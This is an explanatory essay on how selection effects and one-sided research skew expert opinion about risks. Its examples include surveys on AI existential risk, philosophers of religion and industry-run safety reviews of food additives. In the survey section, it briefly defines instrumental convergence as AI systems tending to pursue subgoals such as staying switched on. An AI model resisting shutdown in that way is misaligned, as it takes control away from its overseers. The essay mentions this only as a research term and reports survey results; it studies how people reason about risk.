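# When only worried researchers study a risk in depth

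## What asymmetric engagement is

Asymmetric engagement occurs when one side of a dispute about a risk has studied it far more than the other. This usually happens without anyone planning it, because people who find a danger plausible have a reason to spend years studying it, while skeptics have other things to do. An outsider who later asks the specialists for their view therefore faces a selection effect, a distortion caused by how the people or evidence in a sample came to be included. The imbalance alone is not a sign that the danger is real or imaginary.

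A reader who looks into some danger may find that nearly everyone who has studied it for years is alarmed, while the critics have read little, and must then decide what to infer. Research on opinion about artificial intelligence has found something close to this. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Field also asked about basic terms from safety research, such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 63% of respondents had at most heard of that term. The least concerned respondents were also the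 least familiar with such concepts.

Two explanations predict the same averages. One is that study changes minds, so skeptics (people who think the risk much smaller than worried researchers do) are skeptical because they have not read the arguments. Field leans toward this explanation, as does the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) includes "Ignorant of Literature" among its types of skeptic. The other is that concern leads to study, because only people persuaded by a first summary go on to learn the vocabulary.

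The survey helps only a little in choosing between them. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, at most ten or so people, and most of them came through a single fellowship program. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which corresponds to roughly 5% of the variation in answers. In one direct test, Field gave each respondent one of four passages at random (three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story) and then repeated the questions. Opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the reading should have changed some people's minds, though five minutes of reading is not much. The most concerned respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about empirical machine learning.

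Asymmetric engagement can distort how a risk is understood by affecting who becomes an expert, which arguments people find, and what information reaches the decision-maker.

### Who becomes an expert

*The Paradox of Expert Opinion* argues that the best-informed opinions also tend to be the most selection-biased. This can happen even if everyone is honest, perfectly rational, and has the same values and starting beliefs. By chance, people come across different evidence. Each then chooses a research field based on how valuable its answers are likely to be, and research on a danger looks more valuable to someone who already suspects the danger is real. The people who enter the field therefore tend to be those whose early evidence happened to point toward the danger.

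One reader of the essay objected by citing Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that rational people with the same starting beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge among them. The essay's author replied that reaching such agreement would require people to share every belief faster than they form new ones. The reply seems right for any actual field, because people choose careers long before they compare beliefs with everyone who chose differently.

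Philosophy of religion, a field unrelated to risk, allows a rough check. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, analyzed answers from 139 philosophers of religion and found that 61.1% were theists. An earlier survey that De Cruz cites found that 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments apparently doesn't produce belief in God very often. Of the 85 theists in De Cruz's sample, only 11 had once been atheists or agnostics, and more respondents had moved from belief to nonbelief (12.2%) than the other way (9.4%). Asked why they chose the field, 43.9% mentioned their upbringing or their religious identity.

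Most of the theists seem to have brought their belief with them. De Cruz cautions that the correlation does not show which way causation runs. The survey would also have missed philosophers who lost interest and left the specialty. Their leaving is an example of the drop-out filter, the process by which people unconvinced at each stage stop studying a claim. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length from an essay in which Philip Trammell described this process. Still, an outsider who took the theist majority as a conclusion reached through study would mostly be counting what people already believed when they enrolled.

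### Which arguments anyone finds

Experts also choose what to look for, and a field of worried researchers will work out in detail how a disaster could happen but may spend much less effort on reasons it wouldn't. This one-sided search can leave good objections undiscovered, even ones that everyone would accept immediately.

It is hard for an outsider to judge what a lack of criticism shows. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a post responding to a talk on the case for AI risk, complains that "We have no good critics". Its author knew of nobody who was both qualified to refute the arguments and seriously invested in doing so. Many critics in machine learning thought the arguments so plainly wrong that they did little more than say so. A comment on the post argues that the lack of informed criticism of "2 + 2 = 4" is strong evidence for it, because so many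 people use the statement that someone would have noticed a flaw. When few people care about a claim, a sound objection may exist that nobody has noticed or written up.

The philosopher Sandy Goldberg, writing in the Illinois Times, sets out three conditions for the similar inference "if this were true, I would have heard". The facts must be easy to observe, competent reporters must be ready to publish them, and the reports must normally reach the listener. Someone who concludes that no good rebuttal exists because it would have surfaced relies on the same conditions. Asymmetric engagement breaks the second condition, because the people able to write the rebuttal are working on other things.

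Bad rebuttals are different from missing ones. In a comment on Noosphere89's post, Raemon recalls reading critics of AI risk over several years, finding that they had not addressed the main points, and becoming more worried as a result. That inference is fair up to a point, but it is weaker if the critics who could have done better were the least inclined to write. Raemon adds that some more recent critics do engage with most of the real points.

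### Odds, updating, and what reaches the decision maker

How much should any of this change a reader's mind? A little arithmetic helps. A probability is a number from 0 to 1, often written as a percentage. Odds express the same thing as a ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. An observation supports a claim if the observation is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two likelihoods gives the strength of the evidence, and a reader updates by multiplying:

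new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance of the observation if it is false)

The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* applies this to a biased coin. The coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three. Both are equally likely at the start, so the odds of a heads-bias are 1 to 1. Each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them. Someone flips the coin ten times and then reports, truthfully, that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. According to the essay, the probability of a heads-bias could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Three possible rules for choosing them give very different results.

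| How the speaker chose | What the listener learns | Odds on a heads-bias | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance and reports them however they land | Three heads; nothing about the other seven flips | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Names three heads at random whenever there are at least three | There were at least three heads | about 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Names every head | Three heads and seven tails | 1 to 16 | 6% |

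A decision maker is mostly in the listener's position. The reports, testimony and estimates that a minister or a foundation sees depend on who spoke and what they chose to mention. For example, published estimates of the chance of a catastrophe come mostly from people who thought it likely enough to be worth estimating. Courts deal with this problem by giving each side an advocate, so that someone has a motive to bring out each piece of evidence. When only one side has studied a risk in depth, the other side has no advocate to bring out its evidence.

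The same arithmetic gives a rough answer to the reader in the opening case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader starts with a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks that if it is real, there is a 90% chance that most specialists will be alarmed. If an institute had picked the specialists by lot and told them to study the question, the chance that most of them would be alarmed over an imaginary danger might be only 10%. Their alarm would then multiply the odds by nine and bring the reader to 50%. If the specialists chose the subject because it already worried them, that chance might be 60%, and the same alarm would multiply the odds by only 1.5, bringing the reader to about 14%.

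So the alarm is still some evidence of danger. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against using selection as an all-purpose excuse for ignoring unwelcome arguments. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* supports this by pointing out that a convincing case for a false claim is hard to build, so a convincing case is some evidence even if the person who built it was hired to. The 60% is difficult to estimate because it depends on what would have happened if the danger had been imaginary, and counting alarmed specialists can't tell us that.

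### How it differs from related biases

Motivated reasoning is judging evidence by whether one likes the conclusion it supports. A smoker who finds a flaw in every study linking tobacco to cancer, and none in the one reassuring study, is reasoning this way. Asymmetric engagement can occur among people who weigh the evidence they see fairly, because the available evidence is itself distorted. The two can coexist. De Cruz cites experiments in which theists rated arguments for God's existence more favorably and atheists rated arguments against it more favorably. Such bias would add to any existing imbalance in the field.

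A person has a conflict of interest when they are responsible for one thing and stand to gain from another. Food Engineering, a trade magazine, gives the example of food additives, where the primary interest is making sure that a substance is safe and the secondary interest is the money a manufacturer makes if it is judged safe. A toxicologist on the manufacturer's payroll has this conflict. A field made up of volunteers who study asteroid impacts out of worry could be badly lopsided even though none of them has a conflict of interest.

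Publication bias is the tendency for striking or favorable results to be published while others are not. If a company runs ten trials of a drug and publishes the three that went well, the other seven still exist, and a regulator can demand them. In asymmetric engagement, there may be no unpublished results to demand, because nobody did the opposing research.

### When the maker does the studying

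The imbalance can just as easily run toward reassurance. The company that wants to sell a product often has the strongest reason to study its safety, and it may be the only party that does. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) reports that for nearly 70 years, companies in the United States have been free to decide for themselves that a new food ingredient is safe and to sell it without telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The legal category for these ingredients is "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS.

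In a study that Food Packaging Forum summarizes, Neltner and colleagues (2013) examined who made 451 GRAS determinations that companies had reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22% of them, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made another 13%. Expert panels made the remaining 290, and one person sat on 128 of those panels. An independent third party never selected the experts. The Pew Charitable Trusts, whose researchers co-wrote the study, calls the conflicts of interest ubiquitous in *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013).

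None of this shows that any of the 451 substances was unsafe, just as the fact that only worried researchers study a danger does not show that it is imaginary. It does show that a finding of safety is weaker evidence than it would be if someone outside the company had also looked. These were also only the determinations that companies chose to report. The FDA has proposed making notification mandatory, and *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the agency was still asking for comments in October 2026. The proposal would keep the exemption from approval before sale. Outsiders would learn which substances there are to study, but they might still not choose to study them.

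### Two errors

A society that misreads a lopsided body of research can pay for protection against a danger that doesn't exist, or dismiss a real one. Field warns that, with AI, undue alarm could mean missed opportunities and skepticism could be catastrophic.

Which error matters more depends on the stakes. By a simple calculation, a precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth buying when the probability of the loss is greater than C divided by L. A $10 million precaution against a $1 billion loss is worth buying if the probability is above 1%. Selection that inflates an estimate from 20% to 40% wouldn't change the decision, but selection that inflates it from 0.5% to 2% would lead someone to buy a precaution that isn't worth $10 million. If the only studies come from the product's maker and they lower the estimate from a true 2% to 0.5%, the buyer skips the precaution,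 saving $10 million but accepting an expected loss of $20 million.

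## How skeptics drop out and believers remain

The economist Philip Trammell described the drop-out filter in the essay that Noosphere89 quotes. Someone hears an unusual claim and listens to a first round of arguments for it. (Trammell's examples are that AI safety research is the most valuable use of charitable money, and that Sikhism is true.) The listener then judges how strong the arguments are, which Trammell treats as their true strength plus a random error that averages zero. Listeners who aren't impressed enough stop there. The rest tell an advocate what still seems wrong with the claim, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and judge again.

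After a few rounds, most people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, because only people who found the earlier arguments convincing went on to hear the deeper ones. Trammell expects that most people picked at random would end up unpersuaded if they had to hear every round.

A little notation shows what the noise does. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the argument's true strength is s, and people carry on if their impression of it is above some bar b. Then:

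share who continue = Φ((s − b) ÷ σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If an argument falls short of the bar by a quarter of a standard deviation, 40% of its listeners remain. If it exceeds the bar by 0.84 standard deviations, 80% remain. So most listeners drop out when an argument is weak, but some almost always remain.

### A thousand people and five rounds

Suppose 1,000 people start, and there are five rounds.

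| People remaining | If each round persuades 40% | If each round persuades 80% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After round 1 | 400 | 800 |
| After round 2 | 160 | 640 |
| After round 3 | 64 | 512 |
| After round 4 | 26 | 410 |
| After round 5 | 10 | 328 |

In both columns, everyone who finishes believes the claim, so polling the finishers shouldn't change a visitor's odds that it is true. The columns differ in how many people left, with 990 in one and 672 in the other.

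Almost nobody records how many people started. A field of 300 specialists could be what remains of about 900 people who found each round fairly convincing, or of about 29,000 who mostly didn't, and the field's size doesn't show which.

If most of the people who left got bored or took another job, their absence is weak evidence about the arguments. It is much stronger evidence if they left because they thought a particular step was wrong. The example also assumes that a person's errors in different rounds are unrelated. If the 40% who accept the first round are easy to persuade and accept everything afterwards too, 400 people finish instead of 10. A large group of survivors can therefore come from strong arguments or from a shared temperament.

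### Why every objection looks weak

Trammell's second point is about a long chain of reasoning in which each step seems plausible by itself. In the 80% column, 200 people leave at the first round, 160 at the second, 128 at the third, 102 at the fourth and 82 at the fifth. Of the 640 people who hear the third round's argument, 512 accept it, so four in five of those who know the argument think the skeptics' objection to it is mistaken. The same is true at every other round, yet two thirds of the original thousand reject the case at some point.

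Believers in this position feel very secure because most people who have studied the arguments agree with them, and each skeptic they talk to raises an objection that most informed people reject. How worried they should be depends on how the arguments fit together. If the conclusion needs all five steps, one good objection to any step defeats it, even if the skeptics disagree about which step fails. If each argument supports the conclusion on its own, a skeptic who rejects one still has to answer the other four.

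People may not leave over a single step. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Noosphere89's post, suggests that they take in all the arguments at different rates and eventually get fed up with the whole thing. Steiner thinks this makes little difference to the result, which seems right about who remains. But this account weakens the second point, because someone who left out of general weariness may have no particular objection for the believers to dismiss.

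Another commenter, 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes, adds that a bad early stage protects the later ones from criticism. Suppose only 10% of people accept the first round, and each of the other four rounds still persuades 80%. Just 59 people then leave after hearing the later arguments, compared with 472 in the original example, so far fewer critics know those arguments. 1a3orn compares this to advance-fee fraud, where an implausible opening story gets rid of anyone who would have caught on later. Even if nobody intends it, belief systems with an off-putting entrance may last longer because few doubters get far enough inside to refute the rest.

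### What Field's survey can separate

Field emailed 1,090 people for a survey of AI experts. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in the Cambridge fellowship through which Field ran the study. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

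Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. A third had never heard of "the AI alignment problem" or had only heard the name. The share was 58% for "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 77% for "coherent extrapolated volition" (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). It was only 2% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

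The link between knowing the safety terms and being worried varied by question. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.30 with agreeing with that statement, but only 0.09 with the view that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

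The off-switch result fits fairly well with Field's view that study changes minds, since instrumental convergence bears directly on whether an AI system would resist being switched off, and the correlation was strongest there. But Trammell's process would produce the same pattern. Many people learn the term "alignment" in an early round, and only those who stay learn "coherent extrapolated volition". Knowing the later terms would correlate with belief even if the arguments were worthless, because people who found the off-switch argument silly would have stopped reading at about the point where those terms appear.

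In the same survey, however, people who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialized machine learning tool, were more likely to say that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about (a correlation of 0.28). A skeptic could use this to argue that worry comes from unfamiliarity with machine learning, just as others could argue that skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Neither inference is safe, because people learn the vocabulary of whatever they already care about.

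The reading experiment was a better test because Field assigned the passages at random. One passage was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, on the alignment problem. Another was from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns about several technologies, and a third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of AI progress in the near future. The baseline was a WIRED news story that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing, but the rise in concern after the reading was too small to distinguish from chance.

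Field suggests that people hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. Another explanation is that the experiment was small. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The passages also presented introductory arguments, and machine learning researchers who had already heard the basic warning without being persuaded had little reason to react differently the second time.

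### An audience that chose to come

A longer exposure, a public event of about an hour at Harvard in March 2026, had a visible effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke, and Greg Kestin of the university's physics department moderated and put counterarguments to him. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report asking the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

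Among the 89 audience members whose two answers the researchers could match, the median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with 5% on a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some of that gap probably comes from the added assumption about unimpeded companies and from two years of AI progress. Much of it must come from self-selection, since these people chose to attend a talk arguing that everyone will die.

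After the event, the median rose to 70%. This somewhat overstates the change, because people chose from wide ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose by about 6 percentage points, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. Answers shifted most among the people who knew the least.

| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
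|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two people changed their answers in the last row, so the experts' apparent doubts don't mean much. The newcomers' answers are more informative and suggest that hearing the arguments does change minds, at least for an evening. However, there was no control group, and the second survey came right after a talk by one of the study's authors, when people may have felt some pressure to give the expected answer. Another 40 people filled in the first survey but not the second. If they were the ones who found the arguments unconvincing, the drop-out filter affected the study itself.

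Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between how familiar audience members were with the topic and how worried they were before the talk. If unfamiliarity were the main source of skepticism, people who knew the topic well should have arrived more worried than the rest. But differences in who chose to attend may have hidden this pattern. Skeptical specialists might come out of professional interest while skeptical newcomers stay home, leaving only worried newcomers in the audience.

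### What philosophers of religion believed first

It is hard to find out what people thought about AI risk before they began to study it. This is easier in philosophy of religion, because most people remember whether they grew up religious.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a large survey of philosophers run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 67% of respondents accepted or leaned toward atheism and 19% toward theism. Among specialists in philosophy of religion, 69.5% favored theism. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that people infer too quickly from the general majority that the case for God is weak, partly because philosophers in general are the wrong experts to count. But the drop-out filter would produce just such a majority among specialists, and the general majority may include many people who left after an early round or never started.

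The gap appears in more than one survey. The first PhilPapers Survey found a similar one, though it included only 47 specialists. De Cruz also cites a survey with 271 specialists, of whom 73.1% were theists, compared with 23.9% of the other respondents.

De Cruz's own survey can be used to estimate roughly what the specialists believed earlier. Of its 139 respondents, 85 were theists. Subtracting the 11 theists who had once been atheists or agnostics, and adding the 17 respondents who had gone from belief to nonbelief, gives an earlier total of 91, or 65%. The respondents' changes of mind seem to have lowered the share of theists slightly, to 61%. On these figures, the theist majority is due entirely to who entered the field, rather than to what they learned afterwards.

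This finding depends on people's memories and still leaves out philosophers who left the specialty. Many of those who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, before they had a specialty. The finding also doesn't mean that study had no effect, since only 18% reported little or no change in their religious views. More often, people said that their beliefs had become better grounded or less extreme, or had changed in some way too complicated to classify.

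Some of the atheists and agnostics in De Cruz's sample don't fit Trammell's model, in which people who stop believing stop studying. One professor told De Cruz of losing a childhood faith during an introductory philosophy course, being badly shaken, and trying ever since to understand what had happened. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been believers. De Cruz suggests that the field attracts people to whom religion matters, whatever they end up believing, which would give lifelong atheists less reason to enter it.

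De Cruz doesn't think that a philosopher should give up a belief just because of this self-selection. A Christian who realizes that their upbringing led them into the field learns about their own motives, but this gives them no independent reason to think their views are mistaken. That seems reasonable for a specialist, who can recheck the arguments, but it is less helpful to an outsider, whose only evidence is the number of specialists on each side. De Cruz also warns of an echo chamber, in which specialists surrounded by people who agree with them overestimate how widely others share their views.

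### Sound arguments leave believers too

Good arguments would also produce the pattern Trammell describes. Nearly everyone who has worked through the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer believes it, while someone who stopped at the first pamphlet may still have doubts. Nobody concludes from this that the link is imaginary. The drop-out filter could lead a field to agree on something false, but pointing to the filter doesn't show that this happened.

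Noosphere89 accepts this and thinks it makes the problem worse. If a few people are much better than everyone else at judging a difficult question, a small, insular group with a strange conclusion may be right, and others may have failed to follow its reasoning. That group looks the same from outside as one that the filter has misled.

Believers such as Raemon also cite the poor quality of their critics' rebuttals as evidence for their view. Noosphere89 replied that bad rebuttals are only limited evidence for the arguments, because selection effects are usually strong and hard to remove. In the model, a critic who left after the first round will write about that round, and believers will already know the second-round reply. We should therefore expect bad criticism from early leavers whether the claim is true or false. Bad criticism from people who had heard every round would be much stronger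 evidence, which is one reason to pay skeptics to study AI risk at length.

### Data that would tell them apart

The most direct test would be to pay 200 randomly chosen academics to spend several weeks studying the arguments and the best replies to them, and pay another 200 to study something unrelated. If learning explains the gap between academics and safety researchers in Field's survey, the first group should end up much closer to the safety researchers' view, whereas if the filter explains it, they should stay near where they began. The pay would have to be high enough to keep nearly everyone to the end, because otherwise skeptics could drop out of the experiment too. Even then, the experiment would show only how persuasive the arguments are, not whether they are correct.

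Evidence that is easier to gather could come from people who entered a field for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, such as an engineer whose employer moves them to a safety team. De Cruz's sample may include some. About 20% mentioned their education, such as an inspiring lecturer, as a reason for specializing, and one atheist graduate student liked that the debates left more obvious things to say than those in metaphysics. If about 60% of such people were also theists, entry by believers would be a poor explanation of the theist majority. If the figure were closer to the 12% to 24% found among other philosophers, entry would explain most of that majority. The reasons would have to be unrelated to faith, which would exclude an inspiring lecturer at a religious college.

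Following the same people over time would also help. The PhilPapers Survey did this with philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020, and found that support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points. Those are net figures, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, and people who were already professors in 2009 were late in the process of choosing a specialty. A study of AI risk would have to start with students who hadn't yet picked a specialty, ask what they thought before they read anything on the subject, and keep surveying those who gave it up, including about why they left.

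## How one-sided search skews the arguments

After a one-sided search, a reader can weigh every published argument correctly and still end up too worried, because no one has looked for the arguments on the other side. Reading specialists' arguments instead of counting how many of them believe a claim is usually good advice, but it may not get around the drop-out filter here.

A small and able community has spent a great deal of time developing arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and no community has put the same effort into looking for arguments against. If the people who found the case absurd had worked on their objections for years instead of moving on, their side might have much stronger arguments.

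Forecasters discussing this compared it to Christian apologetics, the organized defense of Christian doctrine. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time anti-apologists. An apologist can point to replies to a long list of common objections, and to arguments most atheists have never heard, and can sincerely feel that the other side has lost the debate. Libertarians and Marxists may feel the same way about their own lists.

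The side with the longer list can also be right, as defenders of evolution were when they built up a similar stock of replies to creationists.

### Twenty considerations on each side

Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose there are 20 considerations suggesting that a danger is real and 20 suggesting that it isn't, all independent and equally strong. Each shifts the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.2 in one direction or the other, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.22. Someone who initially thought the danger was 50% likely to be real and then learned all 40 considerations would still think it was 50% likely.

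Now suppose that worried researchers have found 16 of their 20 considerations and skeptics have found only 4 of theirs. A reader who simply counts them gets:

log odds = 0.2 × (16 − 4) = 2.4

odds = e^2.4 ≈ 11 to 1

probability = 11 ÷ 12 ≈ 92%

Every argument the reader saw was sound. The trouble is that 16 reassuring considerations are missing, compared with 4 worrying ones.

Knowing how hard each side searched would correct this. Suppose a year of work by one research team has a 20% chance of turning up any given consideration that is still undiscovered. After n team-years:

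share found = 1 − 0.8^n

In one team-year, researchers find 20% of the considerations on a side, or 4 of the 20. In seven, they find 79%, or about 16. If worried researchers put in seven team-years and skeptics put in one, a reader who knows this should expect a split of about 16 to 4 even if the full set is balanced. The reader can divide each count by the share that the search should have found, which gives about 20 on each side and brings their estimate back to 50%.

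The correction is rough when one side has hardly searched. If the skeptics had found five objections in their single year, the same division would give 25 on their side, and the reader's estimate would fall to 27%. With three objections, it would rise to 73%. In real disputes, people also don't know the 20% figure or how many considerations there are to find.

People also seem to correct too little for one-sided evidence on their own. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) showed some people the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute and showed others, called jurors, both sides. Participants then predicted how many jurors would favor the plaintiff. Those who had seen one side leaned toward it in their predictions, and they were more confident but generally less accurate than people who had seen both sides.

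### When both sides keep looking

Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't think this problem is serious for AI risk, because the debate is old and people have put a lot of effort into arguments on both sides. Even if the worried side were still searching ten times as hard, that would matter much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, since fewer arguments are left to find.

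The example supports this. Suppose the worried side has found 19 considerations in about 13 team-years and the skeptics have found 16 in about 7. The worried side is still six team-years ahead, but the reader's log odds are now 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, or a probability of about 65%. If the worried side put in 70 team-years against the skeptics' 7, it would find all 20 of its considerations, but the reader's probability would rise only to 69%.

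The reply works less well if the two sides search in different ways. Bensinger thinks more total effort may have gone into arguing against AI risk than for it, but that the effort was shallower, like that put into winning an office argument or writing a popular editorial. Suppose that 8 of the 20 reassuring considerations come up easily in conversation and the other 12 take months of full-time work to find. Casual critics will find only the first 8, however many critics there are.

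| Worrying considerations found | Reassuring considerations found | Log odds | Reader's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 19 | 8 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 19 | 16 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 50% |

Bensinger also argues that machine learning researchers far outnumber people who work on existential risk from AI, and that they have financial and social reasons to say their field is safe. But Bensinger adds that academics often find it easiest to ignore the subject, and a large group that isn't searching won't find anything. So part of the disagreement is about how many people have spent months looking for reasons why advanced AI would turn out safe, which one could check.

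### Checking unwelcome results harder

A field that looks equally hard for evidence on both sides can still end up with a skewed collection if its members check unwelcome results more carefully. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, examines what happens when people who disagree read the same mixed evidence. In the classic experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty conflicting studies of whether it deters murder. The two groups moved further apart after reading them.

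People in such experiments tend to read the studies they dislike more closely and make largely fair criticisms of them, but they don't look as hard for flaws in the studies they like.

Kelly describes a related habit in how people explain facts. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbor. A believer in deterrence accepts deterrence as the explanation and looks no further. A disbeliever looks for some other difference between the states, and if he finds a plausible one, he is right to treat the murder rates as weaker evidence for deterrence. How strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends partly on which alternatives a person has thought of.

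Suppose there are ten studies on each side, and five on each side have a serious flaw. A believer finds four of the five flaws in the unwelcome studies but only one of the five in the welcome ones, so nine welcome studies survive against six unwelcome ones. A disbeliever does the reverse. If each surviving study shifts the log odds by 0.2 toward its side, a believer who started at 60% ends at 73% and a disbeliever who started at 40% ends at 27%, even though every flaw they found was real.

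*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) describes Kelly as giving a fairly narrow defense of this kind of scrutiny as rational in practice, since time is limited and scientists also spend more of it on results that don't fit the accepted theory. Kelly thinks that a person who doesn't know about the skew can reasonably believe what their evidence supports. For example, someone whose only informant passes on all the bad news about a man and none of the good can reasonably think badly of him, but should adjust that view after learning what the informant has been doing. Similarly, people who know about asymmetric scrutiny should be less confident of beliefs that have probably benefited from it, especially ones they have held for a long time.

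A colleague with the opposite view would catch many of the flaws that a believer misses. When nearly everyone who studies a risk is worried about it, an alarming result can have many readers but none who badly wants to find a flaw in it. A company's safety department may be just as uncritical of reassuring results.

### The same data in 71 teams

Borjas and Breznau (2026) thought they had observed this in actual research. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, they reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

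Borjas and Breznau reported that teams favoring immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programs, while teams opposed to it tended to find the reverse. The raw average estimates were close, at 0.014 for the first group and −0.019 for the second. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, skills, experience and size, Borjas and Breznau put the gap at 0.085, roughly the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. Combinations of five design choices accounted for about two thirds of this gap. These choices included whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by each year's arrivals, and whether to include the 2016 survey data.

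They suggest an explanation that doesn't involve cheating. Research takes time, so a researcher who finds a result that makes a good story may stop looking for others. That would be one-sided search within a single project.

But the finding may not hold up. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but objected to how Borjas and Breznau coded the teams' disciplines. The coding effectively removed 80 data points from four teams whose results went against the hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A blog post about the critique, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, adds that the effect appears only after controlling for discipline, and that the original paper doesn't explain why discipline would have hidden it.

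In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was any coding error and stand by their conclusions. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) point out that their critics have published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with every study, and they take this record as a sign of bias. It might be a reason to wonder how the critics choose what to check and publish, but it doesn't settle whether the four teams belong in the analysis.

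Two pairs of researchers ran many versions of the analysis on the same data. Borjas and Breznau found an ideological effect in 88% of 883 models, by a fairly lenient standard of significance. Auspurg and Brüderl found one in 3 of 84. With only nine anti-immigration teams, the evidence for ideological bias is too fragile to rely on. The wide spread of the teams' estimates is better established, and it means that a researcher who stops at the first answer they like will often be able to find one.

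### What adding counterarguments did

If the public sees only the arguments that worried researchers have found, showing people objections too should change their estimates of the risk. Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried something like this after writing up a set of arguments for AI risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes their poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one argument, and then estimated it again.

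*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* listed counterarguments below each argument in some rounds. One argument is that competition can produce outcomes nobody wants, and that AI will make such competition more intense. The counterargument is that it isn't clear which way AI would push the world's many competitive situations. When people saw objections like this one, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

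A few lines of opposition seem to have reversed the direction of the average response. But the first set of figures comes from only 40 people, and AI Impacts compared different rounds of polling instead of randomly assigning people to see the objections or not. People may also have reacted to the presence of a counterargument, whatever its quality. A reader of AI Impacts' post suggested following each counterargument with a response, which might have reversed the direction again or canceled the effect.

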